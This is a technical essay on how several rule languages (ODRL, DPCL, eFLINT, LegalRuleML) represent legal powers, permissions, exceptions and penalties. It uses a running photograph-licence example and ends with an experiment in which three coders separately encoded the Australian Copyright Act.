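Jones and Sergot explained power through acts that count as other acts. In Sileno and colleagues' summary, certain behaviour by certain people counts within an institution as a way of establishing a legal state of affairs. In a university department, for example, a secretary's signature may count as her employer's. *Guidelines for NMAS Applied to Calculemus-FLINT* (van Doesburg and van Engers, 2020) gives the general form, "X counts-as Y in context C".

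For clause 5 the account has three steps:

1. Ben signs a letter to Falk, which is a physical act.
2. Under the licence, that letter counts as authorising Falk.
3. Under the licence, authorising Falk gives it a liberty, with respect to Ana, to copy the photographs.

Ben has the power because steps 2 and 3 hold for his letters. If a stranger signs the same letter, step 2 fails and the letter is void. None of the steps requires Ben to have permission to sign, so even if his employer forbade him to sign any letters that week, a letter he signed would still authorise Falk.

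The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided the specification of a power into three parts: who qualifies to use it, how they must use it, and which legal positions it can change. Clause 5 specifies who can use the power and which positions it changes, but not how it must be used, so whoever encodes the clause has to decide whether an email, a click in the store or a message from the AI agent counts as using it. Clause 6 does not specify what counts as notice.

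Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, criticise a model of power that lists who can exercise a power, such as professors who can oblige students to write a conference paper, but never defines what exercising it means. They accept that programmers must simplify, provided there is first a precise account of what is being simplified.

### Delegation in ODRL

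Kebede, Sileno and van Engers (2020), in *A critical reflection on ODRL*, tried to use ODRL for data-sharing agreements in healthcare and logistics. In their main case, a Dutch company that keeps a registry of patient data gives a Belgian company access and lets it pass that access on to a third company. They tried three encodings.

| What the policy permits | What this achieves | What goes wrong |
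|---|---|---|
| `transfer` of the dataset | The Belgian company becomes the owner and can pass the data on | The Dutch company loses its own rights, including any veto |
| `grantUse`, with `nextPolicy` pointing to terms that permit reading | The Belgian company can set terms for the third company | The third company cannot pass access on |
| `grantUse`, with `nextPolicy` pointing to terms that also permit `grantUse` | The third company can pass access on once | Every further level needs another policy |

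Kebede and colleagues conclude that ODRL cannot represent a chain of unspecified length. They do not discuss a policy that names itself under `nextPolicy`. The syntax they use does not seem to rule out such a policy, which would pass the same terms down a chain of any length.

The second encoding comes closest to clause 5. Ana would permit Ben to `grantUse` and point `nextPolicy` to terms that permit copying for the book. She could limit him to one firm with a constraint on `count`, the number of times someone has performed the action. But if Ben authorises Falk and Falk copies a photograph, a program that checks the log against the agreement accepts Ben's grant, finds no Permission for Falk, and reports a breach. The terms under `nextPolicy` do not give Falk a Permission because they are a Set, which grants nothing by itself. ODRL defines the effect of `grantUse` only in English. Kebede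 and colleagues trace this to ODRL's lack of any machine-readable way to define what an action changes.

ODRL cannot represent revocation for the same reason. A constraint can give a Permission an end date, but ODRL has no way to state that one party's act ends it, such as a patient withdrawing consent or Ana giving notice under clause 6.

An earlier study of electronic health records, by Grunwell and Sahama, concluded that ODRL meets the requirements for delegating access. Kebede and colleagues reply that this may be true of static policies. The two findings are compatible, since a policy can describe a delegation that has already happened, with its recipient and end date, without giving anyone the power to delegate. W3C's stated aim also covered only permission, prohibition and obligation statements, so ODRL's designers did not promise support for powers.

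Kebede and colleagues also classify a Duty attached to a Permission as a power, such as the duty to pay 500 euros before using a dataset. By the test applied to clause 2, such a payment is only a condition, because the person paying does not declare a legal change.

### Who may declare a breach

ODRL also does not specify who decides whether someone has broken a rule. Suppose Ana had added a fee for late deletion, and Ben's log shows that he deleted a copy on day 29, but Ana finds the same copy in a backup on day 35. Somebody has to establish the breach before the fee falls due. *Formal Semantics and Foundational Grounding for Comparable ODRL Policies in Dataspace*, a workshop paper by Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, points out that because ODRL doesn't assign this authority, two readers can interpret the same policy in incompatible ways.

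In *What Does ODRL Mean?*, Mustafa, Lange and colleagues (2026) propose that if people can break a norm and breaches have consequences, the language needs both positions about conduct and positions about changing positions. They apply this principle to ODRL using UFO-L, an ontology, or formal catalogue, of the kinds of legal relation and how they connect. *Legal Power-Subjection Relations*, an earlier analysis based on UFO-L, treats some powers as primitive because institutional acts generate other legal relations from them, including further powers.

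In this scheme, each active ODRL rule becomes a relation between two parties. According to Mustafa and colleagues, this extends ODRL's coverage from two legal positions to all eight. The UFO-L term for a liability is "subjection", and the authority to declare a violation is represented explicitly as a power paired with a subjection. If Ana holds the power in the backup dispute, Ben has the subjection, and the fee becomes due when she declares a violation.

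Besides the missing default rule, the analysis shows that the formal semantics covers only achievement obligations, which require someone to bring about a result, such as deleting a copy. The semantics does not cover obligations to maintain something throughout a period, such as keeping the originals unaltered.

Mustafa and colleagues checked their axioms in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows. They also ran 39 test problems through the automated reasoning programs Vampire, E and Z3. These checks can catch contradictions and faulty derivations, but they cannot show that W3C or the parties to a licence would agree with the axioms' reading of ODRL.

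An ODRL consequence or remedy applies only after a breach, so the language already presupposes a power to establish breaches, which the mapping makes explicit. In practice, whoever runs the evaluating program exercises that power, which for this licence would be Ana's store. W3C's text does not name a holder, so any mapping that assigns the power to Ana, the store or a neutral arbiter adds to the standard. The mapping also helps little with clauses 5 and 6. A power to declare breaches follows from having rules that can be broken, but Ben's power to authorise a firm does not follow from any rule in the file. Ana would still need a way to write that power, and W3C's *Formal Semantics*, still a draft, lists no powers among the concepts that an evaluating program must support.

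Before this mapping, Sileno, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2022) had already observed in *DPCL* that an actor always has to monitor a rule and declare its violation. In their notation, a duty with a deadline can be rewritten so that, once the deadline passes, the party owed the duty gains a power to declare the breach.

### Clauses 5 and 6 in DPCL

DPCL, which some of its documentation spells DCPL, has an object type for each of Hohfeld's eight positions. The notation uses a few symbols. A name with `#` is an action, `+` creates an object and `-` removes one. The arrow `->` means "as long as the left side holds, so does the right", and `=>` means "when the left side happens, the right side follows". The two clauses could look like this:

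```
unused -> power {
  holder: ben
  action: #authorise { firm: printing_firm }
  consequence: +printing {
    owner: ana
    firm: action.firm
  }
}

+printing => -unused

printing(owner, firm) {
  liberty {
    holder: firm
    counterparty: owner
    action: #copy { item: photographs }
  }
}

power {
  holder: ana
  action: #give_notice
  consequence: +notice { expiry: now() + 7d }
}

now() > notice.expiry -> expired
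+expired => -copying
+expired => -unused
```

The first block is Ben's power, which exists as long as the marker `unused` does. The store sets that marker when the licence begins. `holder` names Ben, `action` is the act that exercises the power, and `consequence` creates a `printing` object for the firm he chose.

The line `+printing => -unused` removes the `unused` marker once the `printing` object exists, so the power ends after one use. If the line began with `#authorise` instead, a stranger who tried to authorise a firm would use up Ben's power.

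The next block defines a `printing` object, which contains the firm's liberty to copy with respect to Ana. For brevity, it omits the limits from clauses 1 and 2. Roth gets no such object because Ben no longer has the power when he writes to Roth. His letter is void, but it is not a breach because nothing prohibits it. This matches the reading of clause 5 chosen earlier.

Ana's power has the same form. Her notice creates an object with an expiry date seven days ahead, and `expired` begins to hold when that date has passed. This removes `copying`, which is an object like `printing` and contains Ben's own liberty. It also removes `unused`, so Ben can no longer authorise anyone. The duty to delete working copies must be outside `copying`, or Ana's notice would release Ben from it. Falk's liberty survives, and a drafter who wants the notice to end it too must add `+expired => -printing`.

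The designers call DPCL a template rather than a fully fledged formal language. DPCL code has to be translated into another language before it can run, and two translators could handle the same lines differently.

UvA CCI's *Comparison with ODRL*, part of DCPL's own documentation, rewrites the 500-euro policy in DCPL but changes its meaning. In the ODRL version, the company must pay before it may use the dataset, whereas in the DCPL version, using the dataset creates a duty to pay afterwards. This is a poor translation, but it captures the reading of clause 2 that cannot be expressed in ODRL, in which copying without paying is lawful and creates a debt.

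### The same clauses in eFLINT

eFLINT can be run directly. van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, base their account of it on 11 software systems that use it, one of them an operational service run by an industrial partner. The language is for programmers, and its parent, FLINT, is for lawyers.

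An eFLINT program describes a state, meaning a set of facts that are currently true, and the acts that change it.

```
Fact owner
Fact licensee
Fact firm
Fact photo
Fact printer Identified by firm
Bool unused
Var days-left Identified by Int

Act authorise Actor licensee Related to firm
  Holds when licensee
  Creates printer(firm) When Holds(licensee) && unused()
  Terminates unused() When Holds(licensee)

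Act print-copy Actor firm Related to photo
  Holds when printer(firm)

Act give-notice Actor owner
  Holds when owner
  Creates days-left(7) When Holds(owner)

Event day-passes
  Creates days-left(days-left - 1)
  Terminates licensee When days-left == 1

+owner(Ana). +licensee(Ben). +unused().
+firm(Falk). +firm(Roth).
authorise(Ben, Falk).
authorise(Ben, Roth).
?printer(Roth).
```

- The `Fact` lines declare the kinds of people and things involved. `printer` marks a firm that Ben has authorised.
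- `Bool unused` is true or false, and `Var days-left` holds one number at a time.
- `authorise` is an act by a licensee concerning a firm. `Holds when` permits it for anyone who is currently a licensee. `Creates` makes the firm an authorised printer, provided that a licensee acted and the power was unused. `Terminates` then uses up the power.
- `print-copy` permits an authorised firm to copy a photograph.
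- `give-notice` permits the owner to start a countdown at seven.
- `day-passes` is an event, so nobody performs it. `Creates` lowers the countdown by one, and `Terminates` ends Ben's status as licensee on the seventh day.
- The lines with `+` set the starting facts. Ben then authorises both firms, and the line with `?` asks whether Roth is an authorised printer. The answer is no.

`authorise` needs the conditions after `When`, even though they look redundant. Since the third version of eFLINT, an act has its effects even when the actor was not permitted to perform it. This rule is meant to keep permission separate from power. Without the conditions, a stranger who performed `authorise` would commit a violation but would still make Falk an authorised printer.

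The place where the drafter puts the limit to one firm therefore determines what happens when Ben writes to Roth.

| Where `unused()` appears in `authorise` | Is the letter to Roth a breach? | May Roth copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | No | Yes |
| After `Conditioned by`, the keyword for preconditions | Yes | Yes |
| After `When`, as in the code | No | No |
| In both places | Yes | No |

A language that has only permissions can record an answer in the middle column but not in the last. In FLINT, as van Doesburg and van Engers define it, an act is valid only if its precondition is true. If someone copied a FLINT precondition into `Conditioned by`, an act that was invalid in FLINT would become forbidden but effective.

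The code uses the positive fact `unused` instead of the negated condition "no firm has been authorised yet" because eFLINT's reference interpreter mishandles negation in some situations. Both firms must be on record before Ben acts. If he authorised a firm that the store had never registered, the interpreter would report a violation, even though clause 5 lets him choose any firm.

eFLINT can also express the counts-as relation. In an auction described by van Binsbergen and colleagues, raising a hand is a physical act that "syncs with" placing a bid, so the hand counts as a bid. A similar line covers Ben's letter:

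```
Physical sign-letter Related to firm
  Syncs with authorise(licensee = actor) When licensee(actor)
```

`Physical` declares an act that people can perform whether or not the licence permits it. `Syncs with` triggers `authorise` at the same moment, but the final condition limits this to letters from a licensee.

The encoding's main weakness is how it handles time. eFLINT has no clock, so the store has to trigger `day-passes` once a day. The countdown also restarts if Ana sends a second notice, which gives Ben extra days that are not in clause 6.

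Symboleo, a language for formalising and executing contracts, includes powers as well as obligations. It is narrower than eFLINT, which is also intended for laws and organisational policies.

### How far a delegation can go

Nested POWER formulas in Allen's language fix the length of a delegation chain, but a reusable definition can easily leave it unlimited. UvA CCI gives a DCPL version of the patient-data case in which a `sharing` object contains a liberty to read the data and a power to share it with any other organisation. Each act of sharing creates another `sharing` object that contains the same power. UvA CCI presents this as an advantage over ODRL, but the organisation that keeps the registry can no longer tell who will end up with its patients' data.

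One way to stop the chain is to give the object a counter, much as XACML's delegation profile can cap the depth of delegation:

```
depth > 0 -> power {
  holder: beneficiary
  action: #share { beneficiary: organization }
  consequence: +sharing {
    grantor: beneficiary
    beneficiary: action.beneficiary
    dataset: dataset
    depth: depth - 1
  }
}
```

If the Dutch organisation shares the data with a depth of 1, the Belgian one can share it once more. The third organisation receives it with a depth of 0, so it can read the data but not share it. Clause 5 needs no counter, because the `printing` object contains no power.

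According to UvA CCI's text, its revocation rule also applies to organisations that received access indirectly, but the printed code removes only the `sharing` objects that the revoking organisation itself granted. If the Dutch organisation revoked the Belgian one's access, the third organisation would keep its access. The code also names the revoking act `#share` instead of `#revoke_access`, the name used in the text, so the same act would both start and end the sharing.

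### Writing down what nobody can change

Neither encoding of clause 6 has a line stating Ben's immunity from having the licence ended faster than the clause allows. Van Doesburg and van Engers report the legal theorist John Salmond's view that an immunity is simply the absence of a power. On that view the encodings are complete, because they give Ana no act that ends the licence at once.

This works only if no other rules apply alongside the licence. Suppose the store's general terms let its owner suspend any user immediately. A program that loads both files would find a power to stop Ben at once and nothing that contradicts it. If the licence expressly stated his immunity, the two files would conflict and someone would have to decide which prevails. In their paper on being allowed and enabled, Sileno and colleagues describe a similar safeguard in legal systems, where an express permission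 can remove lower authorities' power to make rules against it.

A test of the eFLINT code should also cover `day-passes`, because whoever runs the store could end Ben's licence in one afternoon by triggering that event seven times.

In *The Implementation of Hohfeldian Legal Concepts with Semantic Web Technologies*, Slootweg, Rutledge and colleagues added the pairs liberty/no-right and immunity/disability to an existing ontology of legal rules. They applied the extended ontology to HIPAA, the American law that protects health information. The ontology uses OWL, a web standard for describing classes and relations, and they wrote the checks in two companion languages, SWRL and SPARQL.

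One of their test cases treats a void act as a breach. A hospital has a liberty to use a patient's health information, and the patient, Fred, has a no-right. When Fred forbids the use anyway, their program reports an infringement. On Hohfeld's account, Fred's order is ineffective, like Ben's letter to Roth, but it wrongs nobody, because his no-right means only that he has no claim that the hospital refrain.

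The study also shows why an unwritten immunity is hard to infer with OWL and SWRL. Both make an open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the data may still be true. A program using them cannot conclude that nobody holds a power just because the data lists none. Slootweg and colleagues therefore used a SPARQL query to test whether a matching position was absent. A program that applied OWL rules alone to the photograph licence would find no power for Ana to end it on the same day, but unless the file stated her disability, it would have to treat the matter as unknown.

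## Recording exceptions, penalties and legal sources in LegalRuleML

Ana's photographs are subject to the law as well as to her licence. A statute may permit an act that clause 4 forbids, a court may settle what clause 2 means, and a legislature may change the damages for infringement. LegalRuleML is an XML format for storing such rules along with their sources, dates and order of priority. It builds on RuleML, an older family of XML formats for if-then rules. OASIS, which publishes open technical standards, set up a committee in January 2012 to develop LegalRuleML and approved it as an OASIS Standard on 30 August 2021.

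LegalRuleML is a format for exchanging rules, and it leaves the choice of logic to the user. *OASIS LegalRuleML* (Palmirani, Paschke and Athan, 2015), a tutorial by members of the committee, lists "logic-neutral" among the format's goals.

### Two kinds of rule and four operators

OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) separates constitutive from prescriptive statements. A constitutive statement defines a concept, such as what it means to transfer ownership, and its conclusion cannot contain an obligation or a permission. A prescriptive statement concludes that something is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. Clause 5 of the photograph licence needs one of each:

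- If Ben signs a letter to a firm, the firm is authorised (constitutive).
- If a firm is authorised, it may copy the photographs (prescriptive).

The first rule is a "counts as" rule of the kind Jones and Sergot described, and together the two reproduce the effect of Ben's power.

Prescriptive statements use four operators. Each can name a Bearer, to whom it is mainly directed, and an AuxiliaryParty, the other party concerned.

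- **Obligation**: the Bearer is legally bound to something, and failing to do it is a violation.
- **Prohibition**: the Bearer is legally bound, and doing it is a violation.
- **Permission**: the Bearer has no Obligation or Prohibition to the contrary.
- **Right**: an operator that "gives a Permission to a party (the Bearer)". It also "implies there are Obligations or Prohibitions on other parties (the AuxiliaryParty)", whose purpose is that the Bearer can eventually exercise the Right.

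A Right is therefore a liberty combined with one or more claims, the same mixture Hohfeld found in Gray's remark about the salad. Encoding clause 1 as a Right would give Ana a duty not to obstruct Ben, and closing the store for all of March could become a breach. The licence contains no such duty, so clause 1 should be a Permission.

Six of Hohfeld's eight positions have no element of their own.

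| Position | Own element | How a file can still express it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | `Obligation`, `Prohibition` | |
| Liberty | `Permission` | |
| Claim | None | The claimant is the AuxiliaryParty of an Obligation or Prohibition |
| No-right | None | The other party is the AuxiliaryParty of a Permission |
| Power | None | A constitutive rule that feeds a prescriptive one |
| Liability | None | The same two rules, seen from the other party's side |
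| Disability, immunity | None | The absence of any such rules |

The `Authority` element comes closest to representing a power, because it names someone who can create, endorse or enforce norms. But it only labels a rule, so a program cannot derive from it what changes when the authority acts. To list the powers over Ben, someone would have to read the rules and find the relevant pairs.

OASIS also distinguishes weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition, from strong permission, which comes from an express rule, usually an exception to a prohibition. No rule in the licence covers Ana's letters, so copying them is weakly but not strongly permitted. A program that accepts weak permission as sufficient applies an open default.

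### Clause 4 with an exception for damaged files

Suppose section 12 of an invented statute permits a licensee to alter a file when this is necessary to preserve it. This fragment encodes clause 4 and the exception, using invented identifiers.

```xml
<lrml:LegalSources>
  <lrml:LegalSource key="clause4" sameAs="urn:example:licence:4"/>
  <lrml:LegalSource key="section12" sameAs="urn:example:statute:12"/>
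</lrml:LegalSources>

<lrml:Context key="contractual">
  <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#clause4"/>
  <lrml:appliesStrength iri="urn:example:defeasible"/>
  <lrml:inScope keyref="#ban"/>
</lrml:Context>
<lrml:Context key="statutory">
  <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#section12"/>
  <lrml:appliesStrength iri="urn:example:defeasible"/>
  <lrml:inScope keyref="#exception"/>
</lrml:Context>

<lrml:Statements key="alterations">
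  <lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="ban">
    <ruleml:Rule key=":ban-rule" closure="universal">
      <ruleml:if>
        <ruleml:Atom key=":alters">
          <ruleml:Rel iri=":altersOriginal"/>
          <ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var>
        </ruleml:Atom>
      </ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:then>
        <lrml:Prohibition>
          <ruleml:slot><lrml:Bearer/><ruleml:Ind>Ben</ruleml:Ind></ruleml:slot>
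          <ruleml:slot><lrml:AuxiliaryParty/><ruleml:Ind>Ana</ruleml:Ind></ruleml:slot>
          <ruleml:Atom key=":does">
            <ruleml:Rel iri=":carriesOut"/>
            <ruleml:Ind>Ben</ruleml:Ind>
            <ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var>
          </ruleml:Atom>
        </lrml:Prohibition>
      </ruleml:then>
    </ruleml:Rule>
  </lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>

  <lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="exception">
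    <ruleml:Rule key=":exception-rule" closure="universal">
      <ruleml:if>
        <ruleml:And>
          <ruleml:Atom keyref=":alters"/>
          <ruleml:Atom>
            <ruleml:Rel iri=":neededToPreserve"/>
            <ruleml:Var>X</ruleml:Var>
          </ruleml:Atom>
        </ruleml:And>
      </ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:then>
        <lrml:Permission>
          <ruleml:slot><lrml:Bearer/><ruleml:Ind>Ben</ruleml:Ind></ruleml:slot>
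          <ruleml:slot><lrml:AuxiliaryParty/><ruleml:Ind>Ana</ruleml:Ind></ruleml:slot>
          <ruleml:Atom keyref=":does"/>
        </lrml:Permission>
      </ruleml:then>
    </ruleml:Rule>
  </lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>

  <lrml:OverrideStatement>
    <lrml:Override over="#exception" under="#ban"/>
  </lrml:OverrideStatement>
</lrml:Statements>
```

Each `Context` links a rule to its source text and marks the rule as defeasible. An `Atom` is a basic statement, made up of a relation (`Rel`) and the things it relates, which are either named individuals (`Ind`) or variables (`Var`). `keyref` reuses an atom defined earlier. In logical notation the rules are much shorter:

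```
ban:        altersOriginal(x) => [FOR] carriesOut(Ben, x)
exception:  altersOriginal(x), neededToPreserve(x) => [PER] carriesOut(Ben, x)
exception > ban
```

Here *x* is a proposed alteration, not a photograph, because the rule "if the photograph is damaged, Ben may alter it" would also let him crop a damaged photograph.

### Working out which rule survives

Defeasible logic is a natural choice for these rules. Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, translate the format into a version of it that has obligations and permissions. Their test for a defeasible conclusion has two parts:

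1. The conclusion is a fact, or an applicable rule supports it. A rule is applicable when all its conditions hold.
2. If the support comes from a rule, every rule for the opposite conclusion is either inapplicable or weaker than an applicable rule on the supporting side.

Under the standard equivalences that OASIS lists, a permission to do something is the negation of a prohibition on it, so the two rules have opposite conclusions. Suppose Ben's agent proposes to rebuild the header of a file that no longer opens and to brighten a dark picture. Both changes would alter an original, but only rebuilding the header is needed to preserve the file.

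**Brightening.** The ban applies. The exception does not, because nothing establishes that the change is needed to preserve the file. No applicable rule opposes the ban, so Ben must not brighten the picture.

In the repair case, both rules apply. The prohibition fails the second part of the test because the permission opposes it and is not weaker. The permission passes because the only rule against it is the prohibition, which is weaker. Ben may therefore repair the file.

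The result for the repair depends on how the encoder marked the rules.

| Encoding | Prohibition on the repair | Permission for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules defeasible, exception overrides ban | Not proved | Proved |
| Both rules defeasible, no override | Not proved | Not proved |
| Exception marked as a defeater | Not proved | Not proved |
| Clause 4 marked as strict | Proved | Not proved |

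A strict rule admits no exceptions, so if an encoder marked clause 4 as strict, section 12 would have no effect. A defeater can block the opposite conclusion but cannot establish its own. In the second and third rows, neither conclusion follows, so the default rule for gaps determines whether the agent may go ahead. With a closed default, the store would refuse the repair that the statute allows.

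An override ranks one specific rule above another, whereas ODRL's `conflict` property and XACML's combining algorithms apply a general policy to conflicts. This helps Ana because a later exception can rank above clause 4 without affecting her other prohibitions.

The encoder still needs a legal reason for the ranking. OASIS mentions three traditional principles, under which the more specific rule, the rule from the higher authority, or the later rule prevails. These can conflict, since a detailed council regulation might be more specific than a constitutional norm but not override it. For the damaged file, the statute prevails on both specificity and authority. `Override` records only which rule wins, so the reason has to go in a comment or in the metadata.

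The reasoning also depends on someone establishing that an alteration is needed. If the agent can add `neededToPreserve` to the store without a check, it can release itself from clause 4 by asserting it.

### Penalties and chains of duties

LegalRuleML expresses what happens after a breach with a suborder list, a sequence in which each item takes effect only after a violation of every item before it. Ana could add two sanctions to clause 3:

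```
[OBL] Ben deletes the copy within 30 days,
[OBL] Ben pays Ana 50 euros,
[PER] Ana closes the store to Ben
```

If Ben deletes the copy late, he owes 50 euros. If he does not pay, Ana may deny him access. In ODRL the chain would have to stop at the 50-euro fee. A permission belongs at the end of the list because nobody can violate it, so any item after it could never take effect.

The list does not show whether Ben must still delete the copy after paying. That depends on the kind of obligation, which the file can specify by linking to an outside vocabulary. *A LegalRuleML specialisation for reporting obligations* (Palmirani, 2024) mentions several kinds, including the persistent obligation, which remains in force after its deadline passes and is presumably the kind Ana wants.

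Statutes often state a penalty separately from the rule it enforces, or apply one penalty to many rules. Here the encoder writes a penalty statement and connects it to the rule with a `Reparation` element. The main example is an Australian law that prohibits credit activity without a licence. Its criminal penalty is 200 penalty units, two years' imprisonment, or both.

Palmirani and colleagues show two encodings of that penalty, labelled Guido and Monica, the first names of the committee's two chairs. Guido's is a suborder list, so prison becomes possible only after the defendant fails to pay. Monica's joins the three options with "or", so a court can impose prison immediately. Monica's is the more natural reading of the statute, but the 2021 specification uses the suborder list. Since the designers themselves encode the same line in two ways, ordinary coders may not agree on an encoding.

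### Sources, dates and rival interpretations

A LegalRuleML file can link each rule, or part of a rule, to the passage it encodes, and these links can be many-to-many. The file can also record the jurisdiction, the authority behind the norm, the author of the encoding, and the dates when the norm is in force and has effect. The end of March 2027 could be such a date for clause 1, but the 30 days in clause 3 don't determine when the clause is in force or has effect, so they have to be written into the rule itself as an ordinary condition.

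OASIS illustrates dated penalties with American statutory damages for copyright infringement. The ordinary minimum rose from $250 to $500 and then to $750, and each version has its own penalty statement, so a program can choose the amount by the date of the infringement. The text of the example puts the second version in force from 31 October 1988, but its table starts the new amounts on 1 March 1995. The minimum for an infringement in 1990 is therefore $500 under the first date and $250 under the second. LegalRuleML can record both dates, but the encoder has to specify which one governs the penalty.

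For disputed texts, the `Alternatives` element groups interpretations that exclude each other. One such text, an Italian law at issue before a court in Bologna, set a freelancer's benefit at 80% of five-twelfths of income, or one third. The benefit was based on income "earned and reported for tax purposes" in the second year before the application. Since people reported income the year after they earned it, no income met both conditions in the same year, and a literal encoding would never award a benefit.

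| Interpretation | Income that counts for an application in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Literal | None |
| Freelancer | Earned in 1996, reported in 1997 |
| Employer | Earned in 1995, reported in 1996 |

The judge chose the freelancer's interpretation. The file stores all three interpretations, and a separate `Context` selects the one the judge chose, so a later user can see both the ruling and the rejected alternatives.

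Ana and Ben could treat clause 2 in the same way. One alternative would make payment a condition of copying, and the other would make it a debt that arises from copying. Allen's MINT helps people choose between readings, and LegalRuleML can record who chose which one and on what authority.

### The GDPR rule base and the European Commission's patterns

The largest known use of LegalRuleML is the DAPRECO knowledge base, which represents provisions of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020, *The DAPRECO knowledge base*). It builds on PrOnto, an existing ontology of privacy concepts, by adding two kinds of if-then rules: ordinary logical implications and deontic statements. Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues (2020) called it the biggest freely available knowledge base in LegalRuleML and input/output logic in *Formalizing GDPR Provisions in Reified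 I/O Logic*. Wiles (2026) still describes it that way in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

Input/output logic treats a norm as a pair, with conditions as input and a normative conclusion as output. The GDPR rules are divided into obligations, permissions and constitutive norms. "Reified" means that events and states are treated as objects, so one rule can refer to a data transfer and another to whether that transfer was voluntary.

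This precision makes the rules hard to write. Wiles cites an example from the project in which people who are blond or not wearing a tie ought to leave the room. The formula needs seven predicates, and Wiles comments that "no lawyer will ever write it". The knowledge base shows that specialists can encode a major regulation in LegalRuleML, but it is weaker evidence that drafters could do so in their ordinary work.

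Palmirani's proposal for encoding duties to report to EU institutions, available on the European Commission's Interoperable Europe portal, has two patterns for the duties of a body that reviews a law. The body must justify its finding if no amendment is necessary, and must present a legislative proposal if one is.

The proposal also shows why derogations need an order. An EU energy regulation requires regional groups (R1). A derogation exempts Cyprus and Malta while they lack a connection to the European gas network (R2), and it ends when they are connected or on 31 December 2029, whichever comes first (R3). The ranking is R3 > R2 > R1, so R2 defeats R1 while the derogation lasts. Once it ends, R3 defeats R2 and the original duty applies again. In Lam and Hashmi's test, R1 does not have to beat R2 by itself, because an opposing rule only has to be weaker than some applicable rule on R1's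 side, here R3.

Palmirani encodes two sentences of another directive in full. The first requires the Commission to submit a report *before* certain delegated acts enter into force. The encoding makes the acts' entry into force the condition for the duty, so read literally, the duty arises when the report should already be with Parliament. The proposal does not include a trial with drafters or a reasoner, either of which might have exposed the error.

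### Programs that can reason with the rules

A LegalRuleML file must be translated before any program can draw conclusions from it. Lam and Hashmi state that a contract in the format is "not intended to be executed directly". In August 2026, Wiles said that LegalRuleML and related standards do not define which obligations follow from which facts.

There are several routes from the file to a verdict:

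- **SPINdle** is a reasoner for defeasible logic. Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, report that Palmirani and Governatori translated LegalRuleML into its input format. This route handles overrides directly, and Lam and Hashmi note that in basic defeasible logic the time to compute all conclusions grows only in proportion to the size of the rules.
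- **SPARQL**, the query language, can also run rules. Gandon, Governatori and Villata extended LegalRuleML's metamodel as an OWL ontology and wrote the norms as SPARQL rules, because OWL lacks exceptions and time management.
- **Wolfram Language** can run the core of the logic behind the GDPR rule base, as Wiles demonstrates with rules in Wolfram's own notation. His program does not yet reason about duties that arise from a violation, so it could not process the chain of sanctions for late deletion.

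Other reasoners, such as DLV2 and Vadalog, might also be suitable, but Robaldo and Pozzato found that people had rarely used them for norms. SPINdle is the most direct choice for Ana's rules because it uses the same logic as the hand calculation above. She would still have to translate the XML and check the result.

### Objections and the designers' replies

The most obvious complaint about LegalRuleML is its verbosity. The fragment for clause 4 and its exception takes about 60 lines, compared with three in logical notation, and the two sentences in Palmirani's example take more than a hundred. OASIS offers a compact form, reusable atoms and shared metadata to reduce the length. Much of what remains records sources and authors, which the logical notation omits. That is a reasonable justification for the length of a regulation that will be amended for decades, but less so for a seven-item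 licence.

LegalRuleML's designers respond to the shortage of engines by saying that the format is meant to carry rules between systems, each of which converts them for its own engine. But each extra translation can change the rules' meaning, as it can with DPCL.

The freedom to choose a logic is the most serious objection. Suppose an encoder forgets the override between clause 4 and section 12. The same two rules then give three different results for the repair:

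| Logic | Result |
|---|---|
| Defeasible logic | Neither the prohibition nor the permission follows |
| Standard deontic logic | A contradiction, from which every statement follows |
| Robaldo and Pozzato's ontology | Both rules hold, and the program reports a conflict |

Robaldo and Pozzato argue that conflicts between norms are common and that legislators need to know about them. Their result would be the most useful here because it would alert Ana to the missing line. They also point out that reified input/output logic represents conflicts as contradictions, so even the GDPR rule base and SPINdle handle them differently.

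OASIS replies that a file can specify how it should be interpreted. An `iri` attribute can point to the intended kind of obligation, and a `Context` can specify how strong a rule is. This works if both programs recognise the vocabulary, the same limitation as with an ODRL profile. The standard does not require it, since conformance depends on whether the XML is valid. Palmirani also acknowledges that the metamodel has no axioms relating the deontic operators, so even the rule that a prohibition is an obligation not to act must come from the logic the user chooses. If Ana and Ben want the same verdict from the same file, their licence should name that logic as well as the format.

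## Checking that an encoding says what the text means

An encoding can misstate the text, or it can state the text correctly and contain rules that conflict or leave acts uncovered. Ana's ODRL file misstates clause 3, because its fixed deadline lets Ben keep some working copies for months too long. A program that checks for contradictions would find nothing wrong because it reads only the file, so someone has to compare the file with the licence.

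The person checking an encoding rarely knows both the law and the notation. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, writing about the GDPR, point out that legal experts have to validate the formulas but are unlikely to know the notation. Mistakes can be expensive. An Australian system known as "robodebt" contained unintended legal errors and raised hundreds of thousands of wrong welfare debts, which led to a class action settlement worth more than $1.8 billion.

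*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift towards treating encoding as interpretation, where many people used to think of it as a literal translation from law into code. Experiments with several coders suggest a reason for the shift.

### Three coders and one Copyright Act

In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia separately encoded the same sections of the country's Copyright Act. They used Turnip, a language for defeasible logic with obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A Turnip file declares its atoms, the basic statements that can be true or false, and then combines them into rules.

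In the first week the coders encoded four exceptions for fair dealing, such as research or study, without contacting each other. At the start of the second week they met for two hours and agreed on a list of atoms. Each then encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. They had up to seven and a half hours each week.

The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of atoms or rules that two coders shared by the average number they had written. They repeated the measurement after cleaning the files by hand, for example by standardising names and tenses.

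| Average similarity | Week 1, no discussion | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
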